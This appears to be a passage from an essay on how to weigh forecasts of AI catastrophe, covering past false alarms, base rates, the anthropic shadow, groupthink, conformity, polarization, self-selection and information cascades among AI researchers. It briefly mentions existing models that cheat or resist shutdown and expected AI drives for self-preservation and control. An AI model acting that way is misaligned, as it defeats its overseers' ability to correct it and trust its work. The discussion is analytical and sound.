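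A listener can detect a failure of nerve. Anyone who checked Campbell's assumptions against published work on rockets could have found his mistake in 1941. Nobody can check a forecast against discoveries that haven't been made yet, and you could defend perpetual motion machines equally well by saying that someone may discover something. An unforeseen discovery could also make AI easier to control. Clarke's distinction is therefore a reason to distrust the word "never", but it doesn't favour either side of the AI debate.

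### Alarms that did not come true

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia among other places, killed millions rather than hundreds of millions. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than populations grew. Ehrlich's defenders can't say that his warning prevented the disaster, because he had written that it would happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and because plant breeders had started work on the new wheat more than twenty years before the book came out.

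In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might escape and turn all living things into what people came to call grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that manufacturing at that scale wouldn't need self-copying machines, so such an accident was unlikely. Nobody has built a machine of this kind, so events haven't tested Drexler's warning, though critics of AI warnings often count it as a false alarm. It is better evidence that a frightening technology can take far longer than forecasters expect, or never arrive.

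The year 2000 computer bug is the hardest of the three to judge. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Some people expected power cuts and empty shops. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare got through almost as well as those that had done a lot. This is the right comparison, since the unprepared show what happens without repairs, but the two groups differed in more than preparation. Many of the unprepared depended less on computers, and some ran software that American suppliers had already fixed.

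There is also direct evidence that the fault was real. Engineers set the clocks forward on test machines and watched programs fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that still had the bug miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The repairs therefore almost certainly prevented a lot of harm. They probably didn't prevent the collapse of society, because if they had, the least prepared countries should have suffered far more than they did.

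### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

The predicted harm doesn't occur if a warning was groundless, or if people heeded it and their precautions worked. People often call this the prevention paradox. Vanston notes in *Better Forecasts* that the best forecasts often don't come true because decision makers act on them.

Precautions can make warnings look much less accurate than they were. Suppose people heed 100 warnings, 50 of them sound, and their precautions prevent 45 of the 50 disasters. A historian who sees only five disasters may conclude that 95% of the warnings were wrong, when only 50% were.

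Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can use the same reasoning to claim that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence. It is more credible if people actually took precautions, if places without them suffered more, and if someone could demonstrate the fault beforehand. The computer bug was easy to demonstrate beforehand, but the evidence that unprepared places suffered more is weak. Claims to have prevented an AI catastrophe would be harder to assess. Engineers can demonstrate some dangerous behaviour in existing systems, but if a global catastrophe doesn't happen, we won't be able to compare our world with one that took no precautions.

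### Why anecdotes can't give a rate

In 1901 Newcomb defended the scientists who had scoffed at a congressionally funded plan to make rain over Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed these scientists for their lack of faith. The scientists were right, but hardly anyone remembers them now.

Wrong dismissals make better stories than correct ones, so people repeat them more often. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and are wrong about 50 of them. If people remember 40% of the mistakes and 1% of the correct dismissals, they remember 20 mistakes and about 10 correct dismissals. About two thirds of the dismissals they remember were wrong, even though the experts were right 95% of the time. Clarke, who admitted that he enjoyed saying "I told you so", relied on a similarly skewed set of examples for his law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible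 is "very probably wrong".

Memory also distorts the record of alarms. People remember someone who predicted a famine that never came, or who foresaw a war that everyone else dismissed, because both make good stories. A warning that led people to fix a problem quietly is much easier to forget.

Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), found the same habit among people who argue about whether anyone can forecast decades ahead. They list a few forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly, depending on which side they take. Muehlhauser instead looked for studies that had checked large numbers of old forecasts.

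### What studies of old forecasts found

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate them. The panel judged about 45% of them accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Pervasive business use of computers was among the best forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

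Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these forecasts. Muehlhauser is somewhat unsure what they meant, but concludes that they were hugely overconfident. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They erred in the opposite direction from Newcomb, expecting too much from technology.

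Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes an older review by George Wise that sorted forecasts into 18 areas. The share that came true ranged from 18% of the 22 forecasts about housing to 78% in the best area. Individual futurists can do much worse. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu rated 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions as correct, though that is one writer's judgment.

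In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best for predicting when something would happen, while consulting experts was best for predicting whether it would. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the reason wasn't clear from the data.

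Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. That counts against the idea that experts generally expect new technology too late, even though recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. But the comparison leaves out predictions that never came true, such as human hibernation, because timing error can be measured only for events that happened.

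These studies also tell us little about dismissals. Researchers collected predictions that something would happen, so their lists include few statements like Newcomb's that something would not. Inventions that nobody foresaw are missing too. To settle how often experts are wrong to dismiss an idea, researchers would have to start with a complete set of dismissals, such as every rejected proposal in an old archive, and follow up each one.

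In 2018 Open Philanthropy funded a larger check, in which Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* set out to verify at least 400 forecasts. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Most forecasters didn't say how confident they were, and reviewers rarely have a simple rival method to compare the forecasts with. A hit rate of 45% can be impressive or terrible, depending on how bold the forecasts were.

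### "Humanity has never gone extinct"

Some people argue that extinction should start with a very low probability because it has never happened to humanity. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns this into a number. If an event hasn't happened in n years, and a person begins by treating every possible yearly rate as equally likely, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is:

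m / (n + m + 1)

Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and 74 years remain until the end of 2100. The rule gives 74 / 300,075, or about 0.025%. That figure covers extinction from every cause, yet it is about a fifteenth of the 0.38% that the median superforecaster gave in 2022 for extinction from AI alone.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom replied to arguments of this kind in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Nobody can look back and find an extinction in her own past, because she wouldn't be there to look. Disasters that would probably have wiped out our ancestors are therefore rarer in the history that survivors see than they really were. Suppose a disaster had probability P, and our ancestors had probability Q of surviving it. Among histories that still contain people, the share in which the disaster happened is:

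PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Only 9% of the possible histories that leave people alive would then include the disaster, so people who estimate the danger from their historical record alone would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive such disasters, the record would show none, however common they were.

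This shows that a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, but not that the danger is high. Some philosophers doubt even the first point, and Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that there is no such bias. Survival can be evidence of safety even for someone who could have observed nothing else. Suppose a captor fires a revolver at a prisoner 20 times, spinning the cylinder before each shot, and the gun is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers. The prisoner would survive 20 shots from the loaded gun only 2.6% of the time. If he is alive, he should be about 97% sure that the gun is empty.

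Scientists can also estimate many natural dangers without using humanity's survival as evidence. For instance, craters on the Moon show how often large rocks hit this part of the solar system, and no impact there could have killed our ancestors.

Neither the clean record nor the correction to it is much evidence about AI. AI didn't exist for almost all of those 300,000 years, so surviving them is evidence about volcanoes, asteroids and disease. Rutherford made a similar mistake when he reassured his friend that a dangerous release of atomic energy would have happened long ago. The planet's age was good evidence that atoms wouldn't explode unprompted, but it wasn't evidence about what people might build.

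### Which past cases resemble AI?

To get a more relevant base rate, a forecaster has to choose a different comparison class, meaning a set of past cases she treats as similar. The table applies Laplace's rule to four classes and uses the observed rate for mammals, some of which have died out. The counts of technologies and predictions are only illustrative.

| Comparison class | Past record | Starting probability |
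|---|---|---|
| Years of human existence | No extinction in 300,000 | 0.025% by 2100 |
| Years since the first atomic bomb | No extinction in 81 | 47% by 2100 |
| Mammal species since 1500 | About 80 of 5,500 died out | 0.2% by 2100 |
| Technologies that transformed society | None of 24 ended humanity | 4% for the next one |
| Dated predictions of the apocalypse | None of 200 came true | 0.5% for the next one |

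The highest figure is nearly 1,900 times the lowest. The 47% comes mostly from the rule, which starts from the assumption that a very dangerous world is as likely as a safe one, and 81 years of survival aren't enough to outweigh it. The other figures aren't much more reliable. If the historian counts 100 transforming technologies instead of 24, the 4% falls to 1%.

Each reference class also reflects an opinion about AI. People drove many of the lost mammals to extinction, so a worried forecaster might narrow that class to species that met a more capable one, and would get a much higher estimate. A less worried forecaster would object that no mammal designed the species that threatened it, as people are doing with AI. The list of failed apocalypse predictions can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The list also combines predictions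 based on scripture with predictions from scientists who could describe a cause.

Newcomb faced the same choice in 1903. Inventors compared flight to the telegraph and the steamship and concluded that people would soon master it too, while he compared it to squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible. He was right that past inventions don't guarantee the next one. But the Wrights had already made hundreds of controlled glides, which were better evidence than either comparison.

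## Is either side of the debate caught in groupthink?

Which past cases a forecaster compares to AI may depend on their colleagues. A researcher whose colleagues fix unreliable software may think of earlier technologies, while one who works on AI safety may think of a species that met a more intelligent one. Each side suspects the other of groupthink, often meaning only that its members agree too readily. Irving Janis, the psychologist who proposed the theory in 1971, used the term much more narrowly.

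### What Janis meant

Janis studied American policy disasters, such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two decisions he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that in the disasters, a small circle of advisers had cared more about agreeing than about examining the alternatives.

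According to the theory Aldag (2022) describes in *Groupthink*, groupthink requires a close-knit group, but closeness alone doesn't cause it. Groupthink is more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a favourite plan, lacks orderly procedures, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and ideologies. Stress adds to the risk, especially when members face a threat and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

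Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, keep quiet about their own doubts and believe that everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

Janis insisted that groupthink requires practically all of these symptoms, along with the preconditions and the poor decision-making that should follow. A rude nickname for opponents is therefore not enough to show it. Janis was also writing about people making urgent decisions together. Neither the tens of thousands of machine learning researchers nor the much smaller AI safety community is a group of that kind. The executives of an AI company deciding under competitive pressure whether to release a model would fit better, but outsiders rarely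 learn how such meetings go.

### How the theory has fared

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed studies of historical decisions and 11 laboratory studies. The evidence for Janis's central condition for groupthink, a close-knit group, was weak. In one experiment, members of less close-knit groups censored themselves more. The evidence on leaders was better, with groups whose leaders pushed their own view usually proposing fewer solutions and using less of the available information. Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser (2001), in *Testing the groupthink model*, found that groups with such leaders showed more symptoms of groupthink, but that members' natural tendency to conform made no difference.

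In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. None had confirmed the whole chain from preconditions through symptoms to bad decisions. They suggest, with some irony, that people may have accepted the theory partly because everyone else did.

Aldag is harsher and thinks the theory survives mainly because it makes a good story. He cites a 2000 experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Even if the theory were worthless, about one result in 23 would look significant by chance.

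### Conformity

Pressure to conform has much better support. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch describes asking 123 college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat with six to eight others, whom Asch had coached to agree on a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People working alone get this wrong less than 1% of the time. Under pressure, the students gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never gave in.

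A single opponent had almost no effect (a 3.6% error rate), two had some (13.6%) and three had nearly the full effect (31.8%). Larger majorities added little. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced errors to 9%.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's conformity experiment in Switzerland with 210 people. They found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that psychologists give a one-sided account of Asch's result, since most of the answers he recorded were independent.

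Nobody can see whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the way that Asch's students could see the right answer. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment in which 90 people identified figures they had seen, while two accomplices of the researchers gave wrong answers. Offering money for accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The study was small, but the result makes sense, because someone who really wants to get a hard question right has good reason to consult others. The researchers who care most about getting AI risk right may therefore defer more to their colleagues, without being cowards.

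### How like-minded groups become more extreme

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they tend to end up further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) traces the research to an experiment by James Stoner, who gave management students dilemmas about risk. In one, they chose the lowest chance of success at which someone should leave a secure job to join a new company. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group. Twelve of the 13 groups accepted more risk than their typical member had. Later experiments showed that groups that start out cautious become more cautious.

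Probability estimates shift in the same way. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, if a group's median rating of an event's likelihood is 6 on a scale from 0 to 8, the group will usually settle on 7, and if the median is 3, it will usually settle on 2. Discussing AI catastrophe should therefore make a worried group more worried and a calm group calmer, even if neither learns anything from outside.

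Sunstein gives two explanations for why people's views shift in a group. People like to compare well with the rest of the group, so they shift once they learn where the others stand. They also hear more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and the members of a worried group know eight for danger and three against. A newcomer who already knows three of the group's arguments for danger and two of its arguments against can learn five new ones for danger but only one against. This can happen even if nobody hides their doubts. Her mistake would be to forget that the group knew more of the arguments for danger than of those against.

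Sunstein notes that groups given material on both sides of an issue did not systematically polarize in experiments by the political scientist James Fishkin. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts argued in separate teams before they mixed. If the teams polarized, the superforecasters' estimates should have fallen during that stage and the experts' should have risen.

Sunstein (2019) points out in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* that a group can also become more extreme because its moderates leave. Suppose half of a group's 100 members put the risk at 10% and half at 30%, for an average of 20%. If 40 of the less worried members leave, the average rises to about 27%, though nobody has changed their mind.

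### Mainstream AI researchers

Surveys show little sign of a stifling consensus among AI researchers. AI Impacts' respondents split almost evenly over whether the danger reaches 10%. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern, but no other worry dominated either. Malicious use (11%) and misinformation (9%) were among the most common.

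Field's survey is better evidence that researchers dismiss a case they have never studied than that they are caught in groupthink. He found two clusters among his 111 respondents. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that its catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a badly behaved system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These clusters aren't a sign of conformity, because people reasoning alone would form them too. Someone who believes that machines will have no goals has no reason to think they would resist being switched off.

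The respondents weren't especially dismissive. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Most (77%) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have held both views. They may have had catastrophes in mind that don't require AGI, or may not have thought about the subject much.

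Field misreports a striking figure in his abstract. He writes that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that a machine with almost any goal would seek power. In his results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more.

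About half of respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 14% of respondents must have agreed with this while knowing no more about instrumental convergence than the name.

Field concludes that a lack of familiarity with safety concepts is strongly associated with a lack of concern. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Much of this correlation may come from a small group of respondents. About 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also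 scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with the concept, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

The survey can't show groupthink, because Field didn't ask whether anyone felt pressure to agree. He favours unfamiliarity as the explanation for scepticism, but self-selection explains the pattern equally well, since sceptics have little reason to learn the vocabulary of AI risk. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, but blaming their worry on ignorance of how AI works would be as weak an argument as blaming scepticism on unfamiliarity.

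The two sides may also honestly disagree about what counts as evidence. In a comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one reader suggests that many machine learning researchers doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. One of Field's respondents said that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows trends can't predict the future. A whole profession could learn this attitude in training and make the same mistake without anyone enforcing conformity. The attitude has already misled people about the speed of AI progress, where trends were a better guide than most forecasters' judgement. The case for catastrophe relies much more on abstract argument, so the same distrust is more reasonable there.

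### The AI safety community

The AI safety community meets more of Janis's preconditions for groupthink. It is small, many of its members know one another through effective altruism, and many depend on the same few funders. They also believe they face a terrible threat, and some see little hope of averting it. Safety researchers who concluded that the danger was tiny would also weaken the case for their own jobs.

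People who work on AI risk answer the charge that they joined for the money by saying that their skills would earn far more at a company that builds AI. That is a good answer, but people who joined for good reasons may still find it hard to change their minds later, when their friendships and income depend on the cause.

The community uses terms that outsiders rarely know. Only 8% of Field's respondents knew much about "coherent extrapolated volition", what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Such terms save time, but they make it easy for members to assume that anyone who doesn't know them hasn't understood the arguments. But every specialty has this problem. About 41% of the same respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a tool from ordinary machine learning.

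Deference to a few thinkers is a more serious charge, because the evidence for Janis's theory is strongest on leaders who push their own view. In one experiment that Esser reviews, groups tended to accept a solution that such a leader had stated early, although members agreed with it less in private. Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to this role. He was early to the subject, is widely read, and is nearly certain of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence soon. But most of the community hasn't adopted his estimate. The safety leaders' median was 25%, and Paul Christiano has bet against Yudkowsky on the pace of AI progress. There may still be pressure against giving very low estimates, if someone who privately believes the risk is 1% would be embarrassed to say so.

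Members can also create a false consensus by choosing whom to listen to. One member might trust only people who have shown that they can reason carefully about strange futures, and find that all of them put the risk above 10%. This rule tends to exclude people who think the risk is small, because they usually have little reason to spend time proving that they can reason about it. Outsiders who try to correct for the community's bias can make it worse. If a politician halves every estimate she hears, a safety researcher who wants her to believe 20% has to say 40%.

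In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in his newsletter The Batch, the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng describes another way alarm can grow. He has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks they feel obliged to stay consistent with a position once they have taken it in public. This is plausible, but Ng names no cases, and praise could push a sceptic to extremes in the same way. He admits that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about policies.

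Ng is exposed to opposing views. In a letter in The Batch (2023), he describes seeking out people who feared extinction and asking how they thought it might happen. In 2026 he wrote that he respected the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely hold this fear. But he also wrote of an "anti-AI coalition" searching for arguments to slow progress, a label that lumps together people with very different worries as if they were one campaign.

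Members of a community can also share a mistake without feeling any pressure to make it. On LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI risk, the researcher Stefan Schubert describes "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how strongly others will react to a future disaster once they see the danger. He thinks there is some of this bias in the AI debate. If he is right, many estimates of the chance of catastrophe are somewhat too high. His being able to post this on LessWrong is evidence against the idea that the community keeps criticism out, though a group can welcome critics and still ignore them.

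### Who joins and who stays away

Two groups can hold very different beliefs even if nobody in either has influenced anyone else. Imagine 1,000 computer science students, of whom 500 put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%, 300 at 5% and 200 at 25%. Their average estimate is 7%. Suppose 1% of the least worried, 5% of the middle group and 20% of the most worried go into AI safety. The 60 students who enter the field have an average estimate of 18%.

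If everyone else went on to build AI, their average estimate would be 6.3%. But some worried people would refuse, and if half of the remaining students who estimated 25% chose other careers, the builders' average would fall to 4.6%. The safety researchers' estimate would then be four times as high, although none of the 1,000 had changed their mind since university.

Selection may also make general forecasters calmer as a group, because those who become convinced that AI is very dangerous may leave to work on the problem. The public debate has the opposite bias because, as Schubert notes, people who think AI is less important take part less.

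Selection also affects how many arguments each side produces. Someone who expects a catastrophe may spend years writing about it, while someone who doesn't may write one blog post and return to other work. A reader will therefore find more arguments for danger than against it, whether or not the danger is real.

Self-selection doesn't make a group wrong. Nearly all astrologers believe in astrology and nearly all cardiologists believe in heart disease, but we trust the cardiologists because they can show their results to people outside their field. Safety researchers can do this when they demonstrate that an existing model cheats or resists shutdown, but they can't yet offer a similar demonstration that AI will cause a catastrophe.

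### Telling conformity from honest agreement

A large number of people who agree may provide surprisingly little evidence. If n people make equally good estimates and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation among the 59 safety leaders were 0.3, their average would be worth about three independent opinions. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' survey would be worth about ten. Nobody knows the true correlations, but shared training, shared reading and conformity would all raise them. The formula also leaves out any bias from who joined the group, which more answers from its members wouldn't remove.

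Private answers can help reveal conformity. According to Sunstein, people in experiments like Asch's make far fewer errors when they answer privately. Researchers could compare what people on each side say in public with what they say anonymously. A large gap would suggest pressure to conform, but a small one wouldn't rule out conformity, because some students in Asch's experiments had come to believe that the majority was right. The next section considers whether worried researchers keep quiet.

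A more informative study would follow newcomers. It could ask applicants to an AI safety fellowship for their estimates, then ask both the successful and the rejected applicants again a year later. If the two groups began with similar estimates and only the fellows' rose, something about the fellowship raised them. To test whether the cause was good arguments or social pressure, the organisers could randomly assign some fellows to a group with one respected sceptic, who says he disagrees but doesn't explain why. If the fellows were conforming, Asch's results suggest that his presence alone would change many of their answers. Fellows persuaded by arguments should change theirs much less. The same experiment would work at an AI company, with a worried colleague in place of the sceptic.

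People who change sides are useful evidence for now, because selection into a field can't explain their new views. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spent decades building AI before they began to warn about it, while Zack Korman went the other way. But famous converts attract attention, so a fair count would also have to include people who changed their minds quietly.

A group caught in groupthink, as Janis described it, would also explain away unwelcome evidence. Neither side has done this consistently with evidence about the speed of AI progress. Safety advocates moved their forecasts later when progress seemed to slow in 2025, and the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have repeatedly moved theirs earlier. The worst examples of explaining away evidence about the danger itself come from the most confident people at each end of the debate, such as David Sacks after GPT-5's launch and, if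 their critics are right, Yudkowsky and Soares.

Neither side meets Janis's standard for groupthink. Self-selection probably distorts the safety community's estimates more than those of mainstream researchers, because worry about AI is a main reason for joining that community, whereas most people become AI researchers for other reasons. So the high estimates common among safety researchers are weak evidence of danger unless their arguments also persuade people who had no prior interest in the subject. Mainstream researchers' lower estimates should also be given less weight, but for a different reason. Many of these researchers have never looked closely at the arguments they reject.

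## Do people who worry about AI keep quiet, and why?

Outsiders usually judge what a profession believes by what its members say in public. If many AI researchers were frightened but kept it to themselves, the field could look more complacent than it is. Legislators would take the silence for calm, and each frightened researcher might make the same mistake about the others, a pattern known as pluralistic ignorance.

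### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. Others sat with two confederates, people secretly working for the researchers. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, the confederates glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. Only 10% of these students reported it. In a third version, three ordinary students sat together. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, anyone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, even after it had filled the room.

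Of the groups of three students, 38% reported the smoke. If each student had behaved as he would alone, with a 25% chance of staying silent, all three would have stayed silent 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and about 98% of the groups would have reported it. There were only eight groups, but luck can't explain a gap that large.

The students who stayed put told the researchers afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. The usual explanation is that each student hid his alarm while he checked how the others were reacting, so everybody saw calm faces. But these students don't seem to have been secretly terrified. The others' calm had changed what they believed as well as what they did. Although an anonymous survey of AI researchers can uncover fear that people hide, it would miss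 any fear that their colleagues' calm had already dispelled.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky built his 2017 essay on AGI around this experiment. He argued that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, but people leave when the alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it and nobody will think them foolish. Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes him as writing that the alarm "tells us that it's socially okay to react to the fire". He thought no event would do the same for AGI.

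So far he has been mostly right about milestones. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, such as winning at chess or Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has managed all of them without producing general agreement that AGI was imminent. The explainer's example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, again without producing that agreement. Ignoring a milestone can be sensible, though. Chess turned out not to need general intelligence, so people were right not to treat a computer's win over the world champion as a sign that AGI was close.

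The waiting-room comparison is weaker in other ways. Latané and Darley's students were strangers with a few minutes to decide, whereas AI researchers have had years and have read one another's answers. Grace's surveys have reported their concern since 2017, and in 2023 many of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By then a worried researcher had little reason to think she was the only one.

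The confederates' calm was also no evidence of safety, because they were following a script. A colleague's calm may be some evidence, since some of the people who are calm about AI know the technology very well. Similarly, if one of the other people in the waiting room had been a firefighter and had gone on writing, staying seated would have been reasonable. The students who ignored the smoke took a foolish risk, but they came to no harm because there was no fire.

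In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues tested directly for pluralistic ignorance in the *NLP Community Metasurvey*, which asked researchers who work on language for their own views and for guesses at their colleagues' views. Of those surveyed, 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents were often wrong about what their colleagues believed. For example, they greatly overestimated how many thought that larger models could solve the field's practical problems. Yudkowsky's account requires the opposite mistake, with researchers thinking their colleagues are less impressed by AI than they really are.

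### How two early speakers can mislead everyone

People can also suppress good evidence without feeling embarrassed. In an information cascade, they follow earlier speakers because that seems the best choice. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the standard model in 1992.

Suppose people say, one after another, whether they think AI is dangerous. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Each also hears the earlier answers, but not the reasons for them, and gives whichever answer then seems more likely, tossing a coin if the two seem equally likely.

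Suppose too that AI is in fact dangerous. The first speaker has only his own evidence, so he wrongly says "safe" one time in three. The second speaker's evidence also points to "safe" one time in three, and then she agrees with him. Two times in three it points to "dangerous", which exactly cancels his verdict, so she tosses her coin and says "safe" in half of those cases. The chance that both of them say "safe" is:

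1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

The third speaker has heard "safe" twice. Even if her own evidence points to danger, the odds are 5 to 4 in favour of safety, so she says "safe" too. Because she would say this whatever her evidence, the fourth speaker learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says "safe", as does everyone after him. The chance that the first two speakers start a correct cascade is 5/9. In 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the third speaker has to start afresh.

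If enough people speak in turn, a wrong cascade takes hold two times in seven, so the group ends up right 71% of the time, only slightly more often than one person alone. If 101 people with equally good evidence of their own voted in secret, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Cascades are fragile, because the agreement of a thousand people may rest on what the first two knew. In this example the odds in favour of "safe" never rise above 5 to 2, however many people repeat it. Someone whose private evidence is right three times in four, or odds of 3 to 1, should therefore trust it over the whole crowd. An employee who has watched an unreleased model misbehave might be in that position. If she speaks up and listeners know how good her evidence is, they should change their minds too.

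The model probably describes specialists less well than people who read headlines, because specialists publish their reasons and can check one another's. It also applies equally to both sides, so if AI is safe, the same calculation gives a 2/9 chance that the first two speakers convince everyone it is dangerous.

### What a warning costs

Reputation is a more one-sided influence. People who warn of extinction will look foolish if it never comes, but if it does, nobody will be left to credit them. A researcher who cared only about how she would be remembered would therefore dismiss the danger, even if she privately put the chance of extinction at 60%.

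This argument applies only to extinction. People could survive a permanent loss of power to AI and remember who had warned them. Smaller incidents can also make a warning look more credible, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did. And when deciding what to say, most people care more about what their colleagues, employers and friends will think this year than about how posterity will judge them.

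Jacob Coxon's case shows that warning about AI can bring personal attacks in the short run. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post on X about the danger of extinction. Perry Metzger, who chairs a group that wants to limit AI regulation, called people who issue such warnings "nuts", according to The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*. The attacks on Coxon's character troubled even Marcus, who thinks Coxon's scenario is absurd. People had spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and, without real evidence, called him a Democratic operative. A colleague who was thinking of speaking out would almost certainly have seen these attacks. But she would also have seen CNN interview Coxon, and she might lose more respect among people who work on AI safety by calling the risk tiny than by warning about it.

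Scientists may understate dangers even when nobody threatens them. *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, argues that scientists value restraint, scepticism and detachment, and so tend to favour the less alarming estimate when they are unsure. One of its best examples is the 2007 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists couldn't yet model it with confidence. The choice was scrupulous, but a reader who took the range at face value would have assumed that the flow would not accelerate at all.

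Brysse and colleagues found several such cases, but that doesn't show that climate scientists always err in this direction. The IPCC's 2007 assessment erred in the other direction when it claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the models of past decades have forecast average temperatures fairly well.

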